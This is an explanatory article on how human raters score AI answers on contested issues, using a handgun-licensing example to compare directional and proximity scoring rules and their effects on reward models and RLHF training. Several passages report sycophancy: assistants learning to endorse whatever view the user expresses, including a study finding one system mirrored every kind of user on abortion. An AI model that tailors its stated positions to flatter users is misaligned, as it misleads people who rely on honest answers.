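# How human raters score AI answers on contested issues, and what reward models learn from the scores

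## From a human rating to a reward model

Companies train AI assistants partly on human judgments. Raters, often called annotators or labellers in the literature, read answers written by a language model and say which ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and can then score any new answer. Further training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. On many questions, raters mostly agree about which answer is better. They often don't on contested issues, where informed people disagree because their values differ. A rater's score may then depend on which side an answer takes and how firmly it takes it.

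Suppose a user asks whether the law should require a licence to own a handgun, and the assistant writes three answers. The firm answer is an uncompromising case for licensing. The mild answer also favours licensing but concedes a good deal to opponents. The balanced answer sets out both cases and favours neither. Each answer's stance is a number, c, whose sign gives the side and whose size gives the strength, with zero as neutral. The firm answer has a stance of +3, the mild one +1 and the balanced one 0.

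Suppose a rater mildly favours licensing, and their ideal point v, the stance they would most like to see, is +1. Under directional scoring, an answer scores higher the more firmly it takes the rater's side, while under proximity scoring it scores higher the closer it is to v.

| Answer | Stance | Rank under directional scoring | Rank under proximity scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | +3 | 1st | 3rd |
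| Mild | +1 | 2nd | 1st |
| Balanced | 0 | 3rd | 2nd |

Both rules rank the mild answer above the balanced one, so a dataset made up of such pairs cannot show which rule the rater follows. Only comparisons with the firm answer can, and its position also matters. At +2, it would be as far from this rater's ideal point as the balanced answer, so the two would tie under proximity scoring.

### From prompts to a trained assistant

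In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. If such a model is given the question "What is the capital of France?", it is likely to continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. To turn the model into an assistant, developers fine-tune it on examples of prompts with good answers. The fine-tuned model's distribution of answers to each prompt is called its base policy. For the handgun question, the model might give mostly balanced answers, some mild ones and an occasional firm one.

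The developer usually collects human judgments next. It picks a set of prompts, has the model write several answers to each, and asks raters to rank the answers or pick the better of two. According to Timoneda, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 answers each, to train the reward model for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way. If several raters have judged the same answers, the developer may pool their verdicts, for example by majority rule. Coyne (2026) treats this pooling as a separate step in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

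The judgments then become training data for the reward model. This is usually also a language model, with an extra layer that turns the text into a single number, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on the method. Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that in production the whole loop runs repeatedly, with new preference data and new reward models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, and he expects the buyer to throw out a good part of the early batches.

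Raters see only a small fraction of the answers an assistant might write. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, stress that the reward model has to generalise to answers raters never saw, to new prompts, and to people outside the rater pool. If raters compared only mild and balanced answers about licensing, the model's score for a firm answer is an extrapolation, and the next stage of training will still use that score.

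### Comparisons, scales and the Bradley-Terry formula

A rater can score an answer on its own, such as 4 out of 5, or compare it with another answer. Lambert reports that the common practice is to train on comparisons and keep the ratings as side information. A developer who has only ratings can create comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

Raters can also indicate how strongly they prefer one answer. A five-point scale might run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while Anthropic's early work used eight points, which left no midpoint for a tie. Anthropic then discarded most of this detail by reducing the eight points to a plain win or loss before training the reward model. For Llama 2, Meta tried to keep some of it by adding a margin to the training formula, which required a bigger gap in reward where raters had a stronger preference.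 Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

The strength of a preference is easy to confuse with the strength of a stance. A rater can be quite certain that a mild answer beats a firm one. A scale that records how much better A is than B measures the rater's preference, and tells the developer nothing about where A or B stands on gun control. (The choice of scale can also change the scores themselves.)

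To get from wins and losses to rewards, developers typically use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is one half. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer the mild answer on licensing to the balanced one, a reward gap of 1 in favour of the mild answer fits almost exactly, since 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is 0.731. A gap of 2 would give 88 per cent, and a gap of 3 about 95. The probability depends only on the gap, so rewards of 1 and 0 give the same result as rewards of 101 and 100.

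Training sets the gap between the two rewards by minimising the total loss over all comparisons, where the loss for each comparison is log(1 + e^(−(reward of the winner − reward of the loser))). When the mild answer's reward is higher by 1, the loss is 0.31 for each comparison it wins and 1.31 for each one it loses. Widening the gap lowers the loss on the 73 comparisons it wins and raises the loss on the 27 it loses. The total is lowest when the predicted probability that the mild answer wins matches the observed 73 per cent.

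That 73 per cent could describe a hundred undecided raters who each lean towards the mild answer, or 73 committed supporters of licensing and 27 committed opponents. The formula gives the same reward gap in both cases. Halpern and colleagues argue that in the second case the developer is settling a disagreement out of sight, rather than estimating a shared judgment from noisy data. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a related result that developers cannot identify the kinds of rater in a mixed pool from pairwise choices alone, and need rankings of three or more answers to do so.

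### The penalty for leaving the base policy

An assistant that chased reward without restraint would exploit every error in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant's distribution of answers moves away from the base policy. The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, training maximises

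average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy, base policy)

where β is the optimisation pressure. A large β makes the penalty light and lets the assistant travel far. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form: multiply each answer's probability under the base policy by e^(β × reward), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

Take the mild and balanced answers again, one point of reward apart, and a base policy that gives the balanced answer 80 per cent of the time and the mild one 20. With β at 1, the mild answer's share rises to about 40 per cent. With β at 5 it rises to 97. So a 73 to 27 split among raters can produce an assistant that sides with the majority almost every time it speaks, though the reward model has recorded the split quite faithfully. Remove the penalty altogether and, as Raheja and Pochhi show, the optimum is to give the top-scoring answer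 always, however narrow its lead. (They put β in front of the penalty, as do many other writers, so in their formulas a large β means *less* pressure.)

### Quality, stance and agreement with the user

The example so far has assumed that raters chose the mild answer for its stance, but they may have had other reasons. Perhaps it was better written, with clearer reasoning and less padding. Or perhaps it agreed with the person who wrote the prompt, and raters liked that. When an assistant learns to endorse whatever view the user has expressed, this is usually called sycophancy.

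An answer's stance is separate from whether it agrees with the user. Suppose the prompt begins, "I've hunted all my life and I find the idea of a licence insulting." An answer against licensing agrees with this user, but the same answer would not agree with a user who campaigns against gun violence. A rater who supports licensing might still score the answer to the hunter well, against their own view, because they believe assistants should be accommodating.

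It can be impossible to tell whether a rater prefers an answer for its stance or because it agrees with the user, since the rater and the user may be the same person. Anthropic's early interface had raters talk with the model and then choose between two replies. An answer that such a rater likes for its stance will very often also agree with what the rater has just typed. Lambert lists as an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, whether someone other than the person who wrote the prompt should do the rating, to avoid sycophancy. But that would make conversations of several turns hard to run, because someone has to choose a reply before the conversation can continue.

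Finished assistants show the difference. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, randomly assigning the user's political identity. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every kind of user, xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position for anyone. GPT's position depended on who was asking, so an average stance would describe it badly. The experiment cannot show that human ratings caused any of this, because system prompts and filters added after training can have similar effects, and developers disclose only part of what they do. Under the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, users may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not infer that wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética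 y valores* (2026) reports.

A reward model outputs a single number, which cannot record any of these distinctions. The mild answer's one-point lead might come entirely from its writing, entirely from its stance, or half from its writing and half from its agreement with the user. All three explanations predict the same 73 per cent, so the comparison cannot show which is right. Their predictions differ once training starts. If the lead came from good writing, the assistant's prose should improve while its politics stay the same. If it came from stance, the assistant drifts towards supporting licensing, and if it came from agreement, towards the views of whichever user it is answering.

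Collecting more data of the same kind does little to show which properties of an answer raters are rewarding, because those properties tend to occur together. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists tone, format, length, the rater's culture and the design of the interface among the things that a single reward combines. Raters tend to favour longer answers, and an answer that sets out two cases will probably be longer than an answer that sets out one, so some of what looks like a preference for balance could be a preference for length. To separate the two, a developer has to build comparisons that hold the writing fixed and vary only the stance, or ask raters about each property separately. Coyne's main recommendation is similar to the second option. Heвould split the rating task into separate dimensions and decide for each one whose judgment should count.

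The ideal point in a score also depends on whose judgment the rater applies. InstructGPT's designers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened prospective raters partly for agreement with themselves. Anthropic's team mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne thinks instructions are often too vague to establish whose judgment to use. A rater asked to check that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. On the handgun question, then, v might be the rater's own view of licensing or the rater's guess at the employer's view.

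### Human ratings in 2026

Human ratings are no longer the main source of reward. In mathematics and coding, developers can often check an answer automatically, for example against a known solution, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes these as the usual domains for training on checkable rewards. A question about gun licensing has no known solution to check against. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws much the same contrast between mathematics, where intelligence can often replace detailed rules, and questions of value, which have no single answer that everyone accepts.

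*JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference judgments and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of supervision for answers that can't be checked. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria against which a judge, often another AI model, marks each answer. AI models now also supply many of the preference judgments. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert calls AI feedback the default and estimates that it costs under a cent per judgment, against $1 to $10 or more for a human one. He also passes on a rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while AI data has little noise but more systematic bias. The leading laboratories still use human preference data and guard it as a competitive advantage, which is one reason outsiders know so little about how raters treat contested issues.

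Written specifications have also become more important. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the vast majority of alignment training for the Claude 4 models used standard chat-based RLHF data. Anthropic has since added training on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants the model to have. But a general principle such as objectivity doesn't settle whether a mild answer on licensing should beat a firm one, so someone still has to decide. If an AI judge decides, it needs its own scoring rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that training on AI feedback may pass on the judge's biases. A judge trained with RLHF could have learned its rule from human raters.

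## Two rules for scoring a stance: direction and distance

Both scoring rules come from the study of elections, with voters in place of raters and candidates in place of answers. Since 1989, political scientists have argued over whether voters prefer the candidate whose position is closest to their own or the one who takes their side most firmly. The handgun example raises the same question about raters and answers. Most of the mathematics applies to AI answers unchanged. The parts that don't apply are mainly those that depend on a candidate winning office and making policy.

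### Distance

The proximity rule goes back to Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). As Merrill and Grofman explain in *A Unified Theory of Voting*, researchers who follow Downs treat voters and candidates as points in a space of policies. A voter's own point is the set of policies they would most like, and they choose the candidate nearest to it. For a single issue, Lewis and King (1999), in *No Evidence on Directional vs. Proximity Voting*, give the usual formula for how much a voter at v likes a candidate at c:

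U = α − β(v − c)²

Here α is the highest score the voter can give, and β, which is positive, sets how fast the score falls with distance. Because the formula squares the distance, doubling a candidate's distance from the voter quadruples the drop in score. For the rater at +1, the score is α − β for the balanced answer and α − 4β for the firm answer at +3. Some researchers use the unsquared distance instead. On a single issue, this doesn't change which of two answers ranks higher, but it does change the gap between their scores.

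### Direction

Rabinowitz and Macdonald (1989), in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting*, began with a different picture of the voter. They assumed that most people have only a diffuse preference for policy to go one way or the other, and that people differ in how intensely they hold it. Such a voter has no exact licensing law in mind. They are for licensing, strongly or weakly, and they like candidates who are for it too. The score is now a product:

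U = α + βvc

The product is positive when voter and candidate are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, and its magnitude grows with the strength of both positions. The rater at +1 therefore scores the firm answer α + 3β, the mild answer α + β and the balanced answer α, which is the baseline.

Under the directional rule, everyone on the same side ranks the candidates in the same order. Lewis and King illustrate this with five US senators of the 1990s, who run from left to right as Kennedy, Nunn, Snowe, Kassebaum and Helms. A proximity voter slightly left of centre likes Snowe best, then Kassebaum, Nunn, Kennedy and Helms. A directional voter in the same place ranks them from left to right, with Kennedy first and Helms last, as does every other directional voter on the liberal side. A voter exactly at the neutral point prefers the most centrist candidate under proximity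 scoring but has no preference under directional scoring, because a position of zero makes every candidate's score zero.

Directional scoring, unlike proximity scoring, needs a neutral point, because the product depends on where zero lies. In *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2008) write the directional score as (v − N)(c − N), where N is the neutral point. Suppose the rater at +1 thinks the developer's "balanced" answer is slanted against licensing and puts the neutral point at +2 on the developer's scale. Relative to that point, the rater is mildly against licensing. Under directional scoring they will now rank the balanced answer first and the firm one last, although their distance from each answer hasn't changed.

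It is also somewhat unclear what v measures. Lewis and King point out that someone who marks a middling value on a survey scale may want a middling policy, or may favor one side without caring much. Proximity scoring assumes the first reading, and directional scoring assumes the second. A developer who asks raters to mark their own position on gun licensing will face the same ambiguity.

Macdonald and Rabinowitz (1993), in *Direction and Uncertainty in a Model of Issue Voting*, extended the directional rule to voters who are unsure. Each voter has some probability of preferring a given direction, and each party some probability of pursuing it. A product suits this case because, if the two probabilities are independent, it equals the chance that rater and answer agree minus the chance that they disagree. On a scale where certainty in favour of licensing is +1, certainty against it is −1 and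 an even chance is 0, a rater who is 65 per cent likely to favour licensing is at +0.3, and an answer that is 95 per cent likely to favour it is at +0.9. The product is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

An older directional model, which Matthews published in 1979, leaves out intensity. Merrill and Grofman (1998) give its formula in *Conceptualizing voter choice for directional and discounting models of two-candidate spatial competition*. On a single issue, the score depends only on whether the rater and the answer are on the same side. A supporter of licensing would score the firm and mild answers equally, and both above any answer against licensing.

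### The region of acceptability

If voters scored by the product alone, they would always rate the most extreme candidate highest. Rabinowitz and Macdonald therefore added a region of acceptability around the neutral point. Voters penalise any candidate outside it as unreasonable.

The 1989 paper did not specify the penalty. According to Volacu, in *Does Voter Distribution Matter in the Directional Model?*, Macdonald, Listhaug and Rabinowitz (1991) later gave an example in *Issues and Party Support in Multiparty Systems*. If the region extends a distance r on either side of neutral, a candidate at a position c beyond it has r(|c| − r) subtracted from their score. Volacu uses a scale from −5 to +5 with r set at 4. A voter at −3 gives the candidate at −4 a score of 12 and the candidate at −5 a score of 11, and so prefers the one at the boundary. But a voter at −5 gives them 20 and 21, and still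 prefers the more extreme candidate. For a voter at v, each further step outwards adds |v| to the score and subtracts r, so the penalty outweighs the gain only for voters inside the region.

Merrill and Grofman consider the region ad hoc because nobody estimates its boundary from data. They also find a sudden drop in support at that boundary implausible. They add that what counts as extreme depends on where the voter stands, so a socialist and a right-wing voter won't draw the boundary in the same place. Westholm (1997), in *Distance versus Direction*, complains more broadly that the directional theory is harder to falsify than the proximity theory. The region adds to that difficulty, because if a supporter of licensing rejects the firm answer, a defender of directional scoring can always reply that the answer was outside the region. To rule this out, a researcher would have to fix the boundary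 before seeing the ratings.

### One formula for both rules

Multiplying out the squared distance shows how closely the two rules are related:

−(v − c)² = 2vc − c² − v²

The term 2vc is the directional score, doubled. A proximity score is therefore a directional score with two quantities taken off. Lewis and King give each of the three terms its own weight:

U = α − βv·v² − βc·c² + β2·(2vc)

Here βv, βc and β2 are separate numbers. When βv and βc are zero and β2 is positive, the formula is the directional rule. When all three are equal and positive, it is the proximity rule. Lewis and King offer the formula as a way to test the two theories and don't suggest that anyone reasons this way.

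The v² term depends only on the rater, so it cancels when one rater compares two answers and matters only when someone compares scores from different raters. For example, a strong supporter of licensing at +3 might read the firm answer while a mild supporter at +1 reads the mild one. Each answer matches its rater's position exactly, so under proximity scoring both raters give full marks. Under directional scoring, the first rater's score is 9β above the baseline and the second's is only β above it. Ratings on a scale could in principle distinguish the two rules here, where comparisons could not, but only if "4 out of 5" means the same thing to both raters. Westholm rejects the equivalent assumption about voters.

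The remaining term, c², makes the real difference between the rules. It penalizes strength, and each rater applies the penalty equally to answers on either side. For the rater at +1, moving from the mild answer to the firm one raises 2vc from 2 to 6, a gain of 4, but it also raises c² from 1 to 9, a loss of 8. Without the penalty, the rater would always want the firmer answer. The penalty makes the score peak and then fall as answers get firmer. Under the general formula, the peak is at (β2/βc) × v. If the two weights are equal, the peak is at v. If βc is half of β2, the peak moves out to 2v, and as βc shrinks towards zero, the peak moves off the end of the scale.

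The penalty for a strong answer is the same for all raters, whichever side they are on, so it is easy to confuse with quality. If supporters and opponents of licensing both mark down the firm answer, they may dislike its strength or its prose. Lewis and King describe the same problem with political parties. An analyst may want to give each party its own constant, to allow for things like scandals. But if each party also has a single fixed position, its c² never varies, and the constant absorbs it. The analyst then can't estimate βc from the data. So a study of AI answers would do well to use several answers of each strength, as well as holding the writing fixed.

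### Discounting and mixed rules

Voters may also back a candidate more extreme than themselves without caring about sides. Grofman proposed in 1985 that voters expect the winner to move policy only part of the way from the status quo to the announced platform, and that they choose the candidate whose likely *result* is closest to what they want. If S is the status quo, c is the candidate's platform, and d is the fraction of the distance voters expect the candidate to cover, the expected policy is S + d(c − S).

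In an example from Merrill and Grofman's book, current policy is at +2, the voter is at +1, and the candidates are at −2 and +3. On distance alone, the voter should choose the candidate at +3. But if the voter expects either candidate to move policy only halfway to their position, the first would bring it to 0 and the second to +2.5, so the candidate at −2 is the better choice. The two candidates are equally good when the voter expects them to move policy two-thirds of the way (d = 2/3). Kedar (2005), in *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties*, found similar reasoning in parliamentary elections, where parties have to share power. Voters who expected bargaining to dilute policy often supported parties more extreme than themselves.

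Raters could do something like discounting, though the parallel is not exact because an AI answer never takes office. A rater might believe that readers absorb only half of what an answer argues, or suspect that the assistant leans against licensing and that one rating will barely change it. Either belief would be a reason to choose a stronger answer than the one they most want to see. This is an inference from how voters behave. The behavior would be hard to detect in raters, because discounting can look exactly like a weaker form of directional scoring.

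To see why, put the status quo at the neutral point, so that the expected policy is simply dc. The discounting voter's score is

−(v − dc)² = 2d·vc − d²c² − v²

Dividing by d leaves 2vc − d·c², plus a term that depends only on the voter. So discounting is the general formula with the charge for strength cut to a fraction d of its usual size. Now take a voter who mixes the two rules, giving weight d to proximity and the rest to direction:

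U = 2(1 − d)vc − d(v − c)²

This also multiplies out to 2vc − d·c² plus a term that depends only on v. Merrill and Grofman proved in 1998 that whenever the status quo is neutral, a voter who discounts and a voter who mixes will make the same choice between any two candidates. A rater at +1 with d at one half would like an answer at +2 best, whether they discount or mix.

Because of this problem, Adams, Bishin and Dow could not distinguish discounting from direction in *Representation in Congressional Campaigns*, a study of US Senate elections. Tomz and Van Houweling avoided the problem by choosing an issue, health care, on which the status quo need not be neutral. The status quo for an AI answer is less clear. It might be current law, the reader's existing belief, or the assistant's usual answer.

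Average scores can fit a mix of the two rules even if each rater uses only one. Suppose half the raters at +1 score answers by 2vc and the other half by −(v − c)². Their average score for any answer matches the score from a rater who mixes the rules equally. Rabinowitz and Macdonald's original paper allowed for a mixed rule, and Merrill and Grofman argue in their book that real voters combine motives. But Tomz and Van Houweling concede that neither ordinary surveys nor their own experiments can settle whether an electorate consists of people who mix the rules, people who each follow one, or some of both. They lean towards differences between people, because different groups in their data judged candidates in different ways.

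### Dominance and ideal-point models in psychology

Psychologists who measure attitudes drew a similar distinction decades earlier. In a dominance model, the more of a trait a person has, the more likely they are to answer positively. For example, people who are better at arithmetic get more sums right on a test. Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010), in *75 Years After Likert*, trace the use of this assumption for rating scales to Rensis Likert's 1932 work. They prefer ideal-point models, which descend from Louis Thurstone's papers of the late 1920s. In these models, people endorse a statement when it is close to their own position. Psychologists also call them "unfolding" models, a term from Clyde Coombs. If you pick up the scale at a person's ideal point and let both ends hang down together, the order from top to bottom is that person's order of preference.

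The two kinds of model differ most over statements in the middle of the scale. Someone may reject the statement "Handgun licensing does about as much good as harm" because they support licensing or because they oppose it. An ideal-point model allows for both, since agreement is highest in the middle and falls on either side. In a dominance model, agreement can only rise or only fall along the scale. Drasgow and colleagues argue that ideal-point models are better for judgments that require introspection. In *If Thurstone Was Right, What Happens When We Factor Analyze Likert Scales?*, Spector and Brannick (2010) agree that these models can represent ratings of attitude and personality better.

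Ideal-point models and proximity scoring are nearly the same idea, but dominance models and directional scoring match only in part. If the answer stays fixed at +1 and the rater varies, dominance and directional scores both rise steadily as the rater becomes more favourable to licensing. If the rater stays fixed and the answer varies, the two can differ. In a standard dominance model, everyone is less likely to respond positively to a more demanding item, just as everyone is less likely to solve a harder sum. Under directional scoring, every rater on the answer's side gives a firmer answer a higher score.

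A closer parallel in psychology is the "wandering vector" model, which J. Douglas Carroll used in 1972. Merrill and Grofman note that its utility function is identical to Rabinowitz and Macdonald's. In a product such as vc, the strength of an answer acts as a slope, so a stronger answer widens the gap between supporters' and opponents' scores.

The psychological evidence also concerns a different task. Replying to Drasgow and colleagues in *Issues not to be overlooked in the dominance versus ideal point controversy*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares accept that introspective answers involve a comparison, but ask what people compare themselves to. For someone rating an AI answer, the ideal point need not be their own opinion. A committed supporter of licensing, at +3, may think an assistant ought to give the balanced answer, at 0. Evidence that people endorse statements close to their own attitudes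 wouldn't show whether this rater's ideal point is +3 or 0.

### Which pairs of answers separate the rules

A critical test is a comparison in which the two rules predict different choices. To find such comparisons, take two answers with stances a and b, where a is the larger number, and call their midpoint m. Subtracting the score of b from the score of a, and leaving out the constant β, gives:

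- under directional scoring, v(a − b)
- under proximity scoring, 2(a − b)(v − m)

Since a − b is positive, a directional rater chooses a whenever v is above zero, and a proximity rater chooses a whenever v is above the midpoint. The two raters disagree only when v lies between zero and the midpoint. Tomz and Van Houweling proved this condition for voters and candidates. Political scientists still build studies on critical tests, as Tiemann did in *Conditions of proximity and directional voting* (2022).

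Consider a rater at +0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1, with three pairs of answers.

| Pair of answers | Midpoint | Directional choice | Proximity choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 and +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| −0.1 and +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| −0.8 and +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

In the first pair, one answer matches the rater's position exactly and the other takes the same side much more firmly. The firmer answer wins under the directional rule, 0.27 to 0.09, but loses under the proximity rule, −0.36 to 0. The second pair is a more demanding test because a rater who follows the proximity rule has to choose an answer on the other side. That answer, at −0.1, leans slightly against licensing but is only 0.4 from the rater's position, while the answer at +0.9 is 0.6 away.

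The third pair is a choice between for and against. Its midpoint is zero, so both rules switch answers at zero and predict the same choice for every rater. Asking how strongly each rater prefers the winner doesn't help either. The two answers are equally strong, so their c² terms cancel, and the gap in scores is 1.6v under the direction rule and 3.2v under the distance rule. The unknown constant β can absorb that factor of two. Making the pair slightly lopsided helps little. With answers at −0.6 and +0.8, the midpoint is +0.1, and the choice is informative only for raters between 0 and +0.1.

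Raters with extreme views cannot provide a critical test. The midpoint between two different answers always falls short of the end of the scale, so a rater at +1 is always beyond it. Tomz and Van Houweling therefore dropped respondents at either end of their scale. They also dropped those at zero, for whom directional theory makes no prediction. They found that the standard seven-point scale in US election surveys produces a clear test in two of 196 arrangements of voter and candidates. A preference dataset could easily be just as uninformative, however large, if most of its pairs set an answer for licensing against one opposed to it.

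To get more critical tests, Tomz and Van Houweling first asked people for their own position and then placed the candidates around it. A study of raters could do the same with answers, but it would need more than one kind of pair because a single choice can have several explanations. Suppose the rater at +0.3 is directional but has a region of acceptability that ends at 0.5. With the penalty from 1991, the score for the answer at +0.9 drops from 0.27 to 0.07, which is lower than the score for the answer at +0.3, as proximity scoring would also predict. The answer at +0.9 still beats the one at −0.1, which scores −0.03. Proximity scoring would predict the opposite, since −0.1 is closer to the rater, so only this second pair shows that the rater is directional.

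Mixed scoring can produce the same two choices. A rater who gives weight d to proximity switches from one answer to the other at d × m instead of at m. The rater at +0.3 will therefore choose +0.3 in the first pair if d is above 0.5, but −0.1 in the second only if d is above 0.75. Someone who picks +0.3 and then +0.9 could be mixing the rules, with d between 0.5 and 0.75, or could be a directional rater with a region of acceptability. Raters at other positions can help distinguish these explanations. If directional raters share a boundary, all those inside the region on the same side favour the stance at that boundary, whereas the favourite stance of raters who mix the rules changes with v.

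Some raters will make mistakes. Tomz and Van Houweling estimated how often this happens from cases in which every rule predicts the same choice, and the pair at −0.8 and +0.8 could be used the same way. If a tenth of raters choose against their own side there, a similar share of the surprising choices in the other pairs may also be errors.

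## What a reward model learns under each rule

The reward an answer receives depends on the scoring rule followed by the raters whose judgments trained the model. It also depends on whether those raters scored answers one at a time or compared them, because the same people's ratings and comparisons can rank different answers first.

### Averaging the ratings

In the simpler case, raters score answers one at a time and the developer fits the reward model by least squares, which minimises the average squared gap between reward and rating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that each answer's reward is then its average rating, if data is unlimited and the model can give any answer any reward. The average means little unless a 4 from one rater expresses the same liking as a 4 from another.

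Under directional scoring, a rater at v gives an answer at c a score of 2vc (the doubled product, which makes the two rules easier to compare). Write v̄ for the pool's mean ideal point. The average score is then

2v̄c

which is a straight line in c. If the mean rater is even slightly in favour of licensing, the line slopes upwards and the best answer is the firmest one available on that side. A more committed pool makes the line steeper without changing where it leads. If the ideal points average zero, the line is flat and every answer gets the same reward. A pool of indifferent raters and a pool split evenly between fervent supporters and fervent opponents both produce this flat line.

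Under proximity scoring with squared distance, the average is

−(c − v̄)² − Var(v)

where Var(v) is the variance of the raters' ideal points. The reward peaks at the mean ideal point. Disagreement among raters lowers every answer's reward by the same amount, so it has no effect on training. A pool with half its raters at +1 and half at −1 gives the balanced answer the highest reward, although no rater has it as their ideal.

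Squaring the distance doesn't change how one rater ranks two answers, but it does change which position gets the highest average score from the pool. The average peaks at the mean ideal point with squared distance and at the median with unsquared distance. If 60 per cent of raters are at +1 and 40 per cent at −1, the peak is at +0.2 with squared distance and +1 with unsquared distance. The claim that proximity leads to moderation is therefore reliable only for squared distance, or for pools whose median rater is moderate.

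Directional scoring has its own qualification, the region of acceptability. If all raters share a boundary and the mean rater is inside it, the 1991 penalty moves the highest-scoring answer from the end of the scale back to the boundary, so the reward is highest for the firmest answer that raters still find reasonable.

A pool of raters that mixes the two rules can still favor a moderate answer. Suppose a share d of the raters use proximity and the rest use direction. Up to a constant, the average score is 2v̄c − dc², which peaks at c = v̄/d. If the mean ideal point is v̄ = 0.2, the peak is at 0.2 when everyone uses proximity and at 0.4 when half do. With that mean and a scale from −1 to +1, the peak stays inside the scale as long as more than a fifth of the raters use proximity.

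### Adding optimisation pressure

Without a penalty for leaving the base policy, training would end up at the peak of the reward. With the penalty, training reweights the base policy by e^(β × reward), so the result depends on both the reward and the base policy.

Suppose the base policy's stances on licensing follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.25, so that the density at c is proportional to e^(−2c²). Let the mean ideal point be 0.2. The directional reward is then 0.4c, and completing the square gives

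e^(−2c²) × e^(0.4βc) = constant × e^(−2(c − 0.1β)²)

This is the same bell curve moved to a mean of 0.1β. The proximity reward, leaving out the constant, is −(c − 0.2)², and the product becomes

e^(−2c²) × e^(−β(c − 0.2)²) = constant × e^(−(2 + β)(c − m)²), with m = 0.4β/(4 + 2β)

The new mean is m and the new variance is 1/(4 + 2β). As β grows, the mean approaches 0.2 and never passes it.

| β | Directional: mean stance | Directional: answers for licensing | Proximity: mean stance | Proximity: answers for licensing |
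|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 66% | 0.10 | 61% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 98% | 0.17 | 79% |

At β = 10, the directionally trained assistant's average answer is five times as firm as the mean rater's ideal. The standard deviation of its answers stays at 0.5 however strong the training is. Under the proximity reward, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 at β = 2 and 0.20 at β = 10, so the assistant gives nearly the same moderate answer every time.

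When the rater pool is evenly split, only this second difference appears. The directional reward is the same for every answer, so training leaves the base policy unchanged, including its occasional firm answers on both sides. Training on the proximity reward keeps the mean at zero but removes the firm answers.

In this example, it would be hard to tell which rule the raters follow under light pressure. To explain why assistants come to agree with users, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that for small β, the change in any bounded property of the answers is roughly β times its covariance with the reward under the base policy. Stance is unbounded here because it is normally distributed, but the exact formulas above behave the same way. The covariance between stance and reward is 0.1 for both rewards, because the c² term is symmetric around neutral and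 drops out. At β = 0.2 the mean stances are 0.020 and 0.018, which no realistic evaluation would tell apart.

That near-tie depends on the base policy being neutral. Suppose it already leans towards licensing, with a mean of 0.6. At β = 2, the directional reward raises the mean to 0.8, while the proximity reward lowers it to 0.4. The policy moves in opposite directions under the two rules from the first step of training, so a developer who wanted to infer the raters' rule from a trained assistant would learn most by starting from a base policy firmer than the mean rater.

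The directional mean can grow without limit because a normal distribution is unbounded, but a real base policy can produce only a limited range of answers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that infinite pressure yields pure reward maximisation only over answers that the base policy could already produce. Reweighting alone therefore can't make an assistant write an uncompromising case for licensing if its base policy never produces one.

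Developers can also apply the reward without further training, by drawing N answers from the base policy and returning the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues treat N as another measure of optimisation pressure. In the example, the directional reward always selects the answer that most firmly favours licensing, and the stance of that answer averages about 0.77 for N = 10 and 1.25 for N = 100. The proximity reward selects the answer whose stance is closest to 0.2.

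### When the data are comparisons

Developers usually train on comparisons, so they rarely use the averaging method described above. To see how much this matters, suppose 60 per cent of raters are at +0.5 and 40 per cent are at −0.5, and they compare four answers, at −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. Each rater chooses without error, and raters for whom two answers tie split evenly between them.

Under proximity scoring, a rater at +0.5 likes the answer at +0.5 best, likes the answers at 0 and +1 equally because they are equally far away, and likes the answer at −0.5 least. A rater at −0.5 likes the answer at −0.5 best and each higher answer less. The table gives the percentage of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column.

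| | over −0.5 | over 0 | over +0.5 | over +1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | – | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 0 | 60 | – | 40 | 70 | 56.7 |
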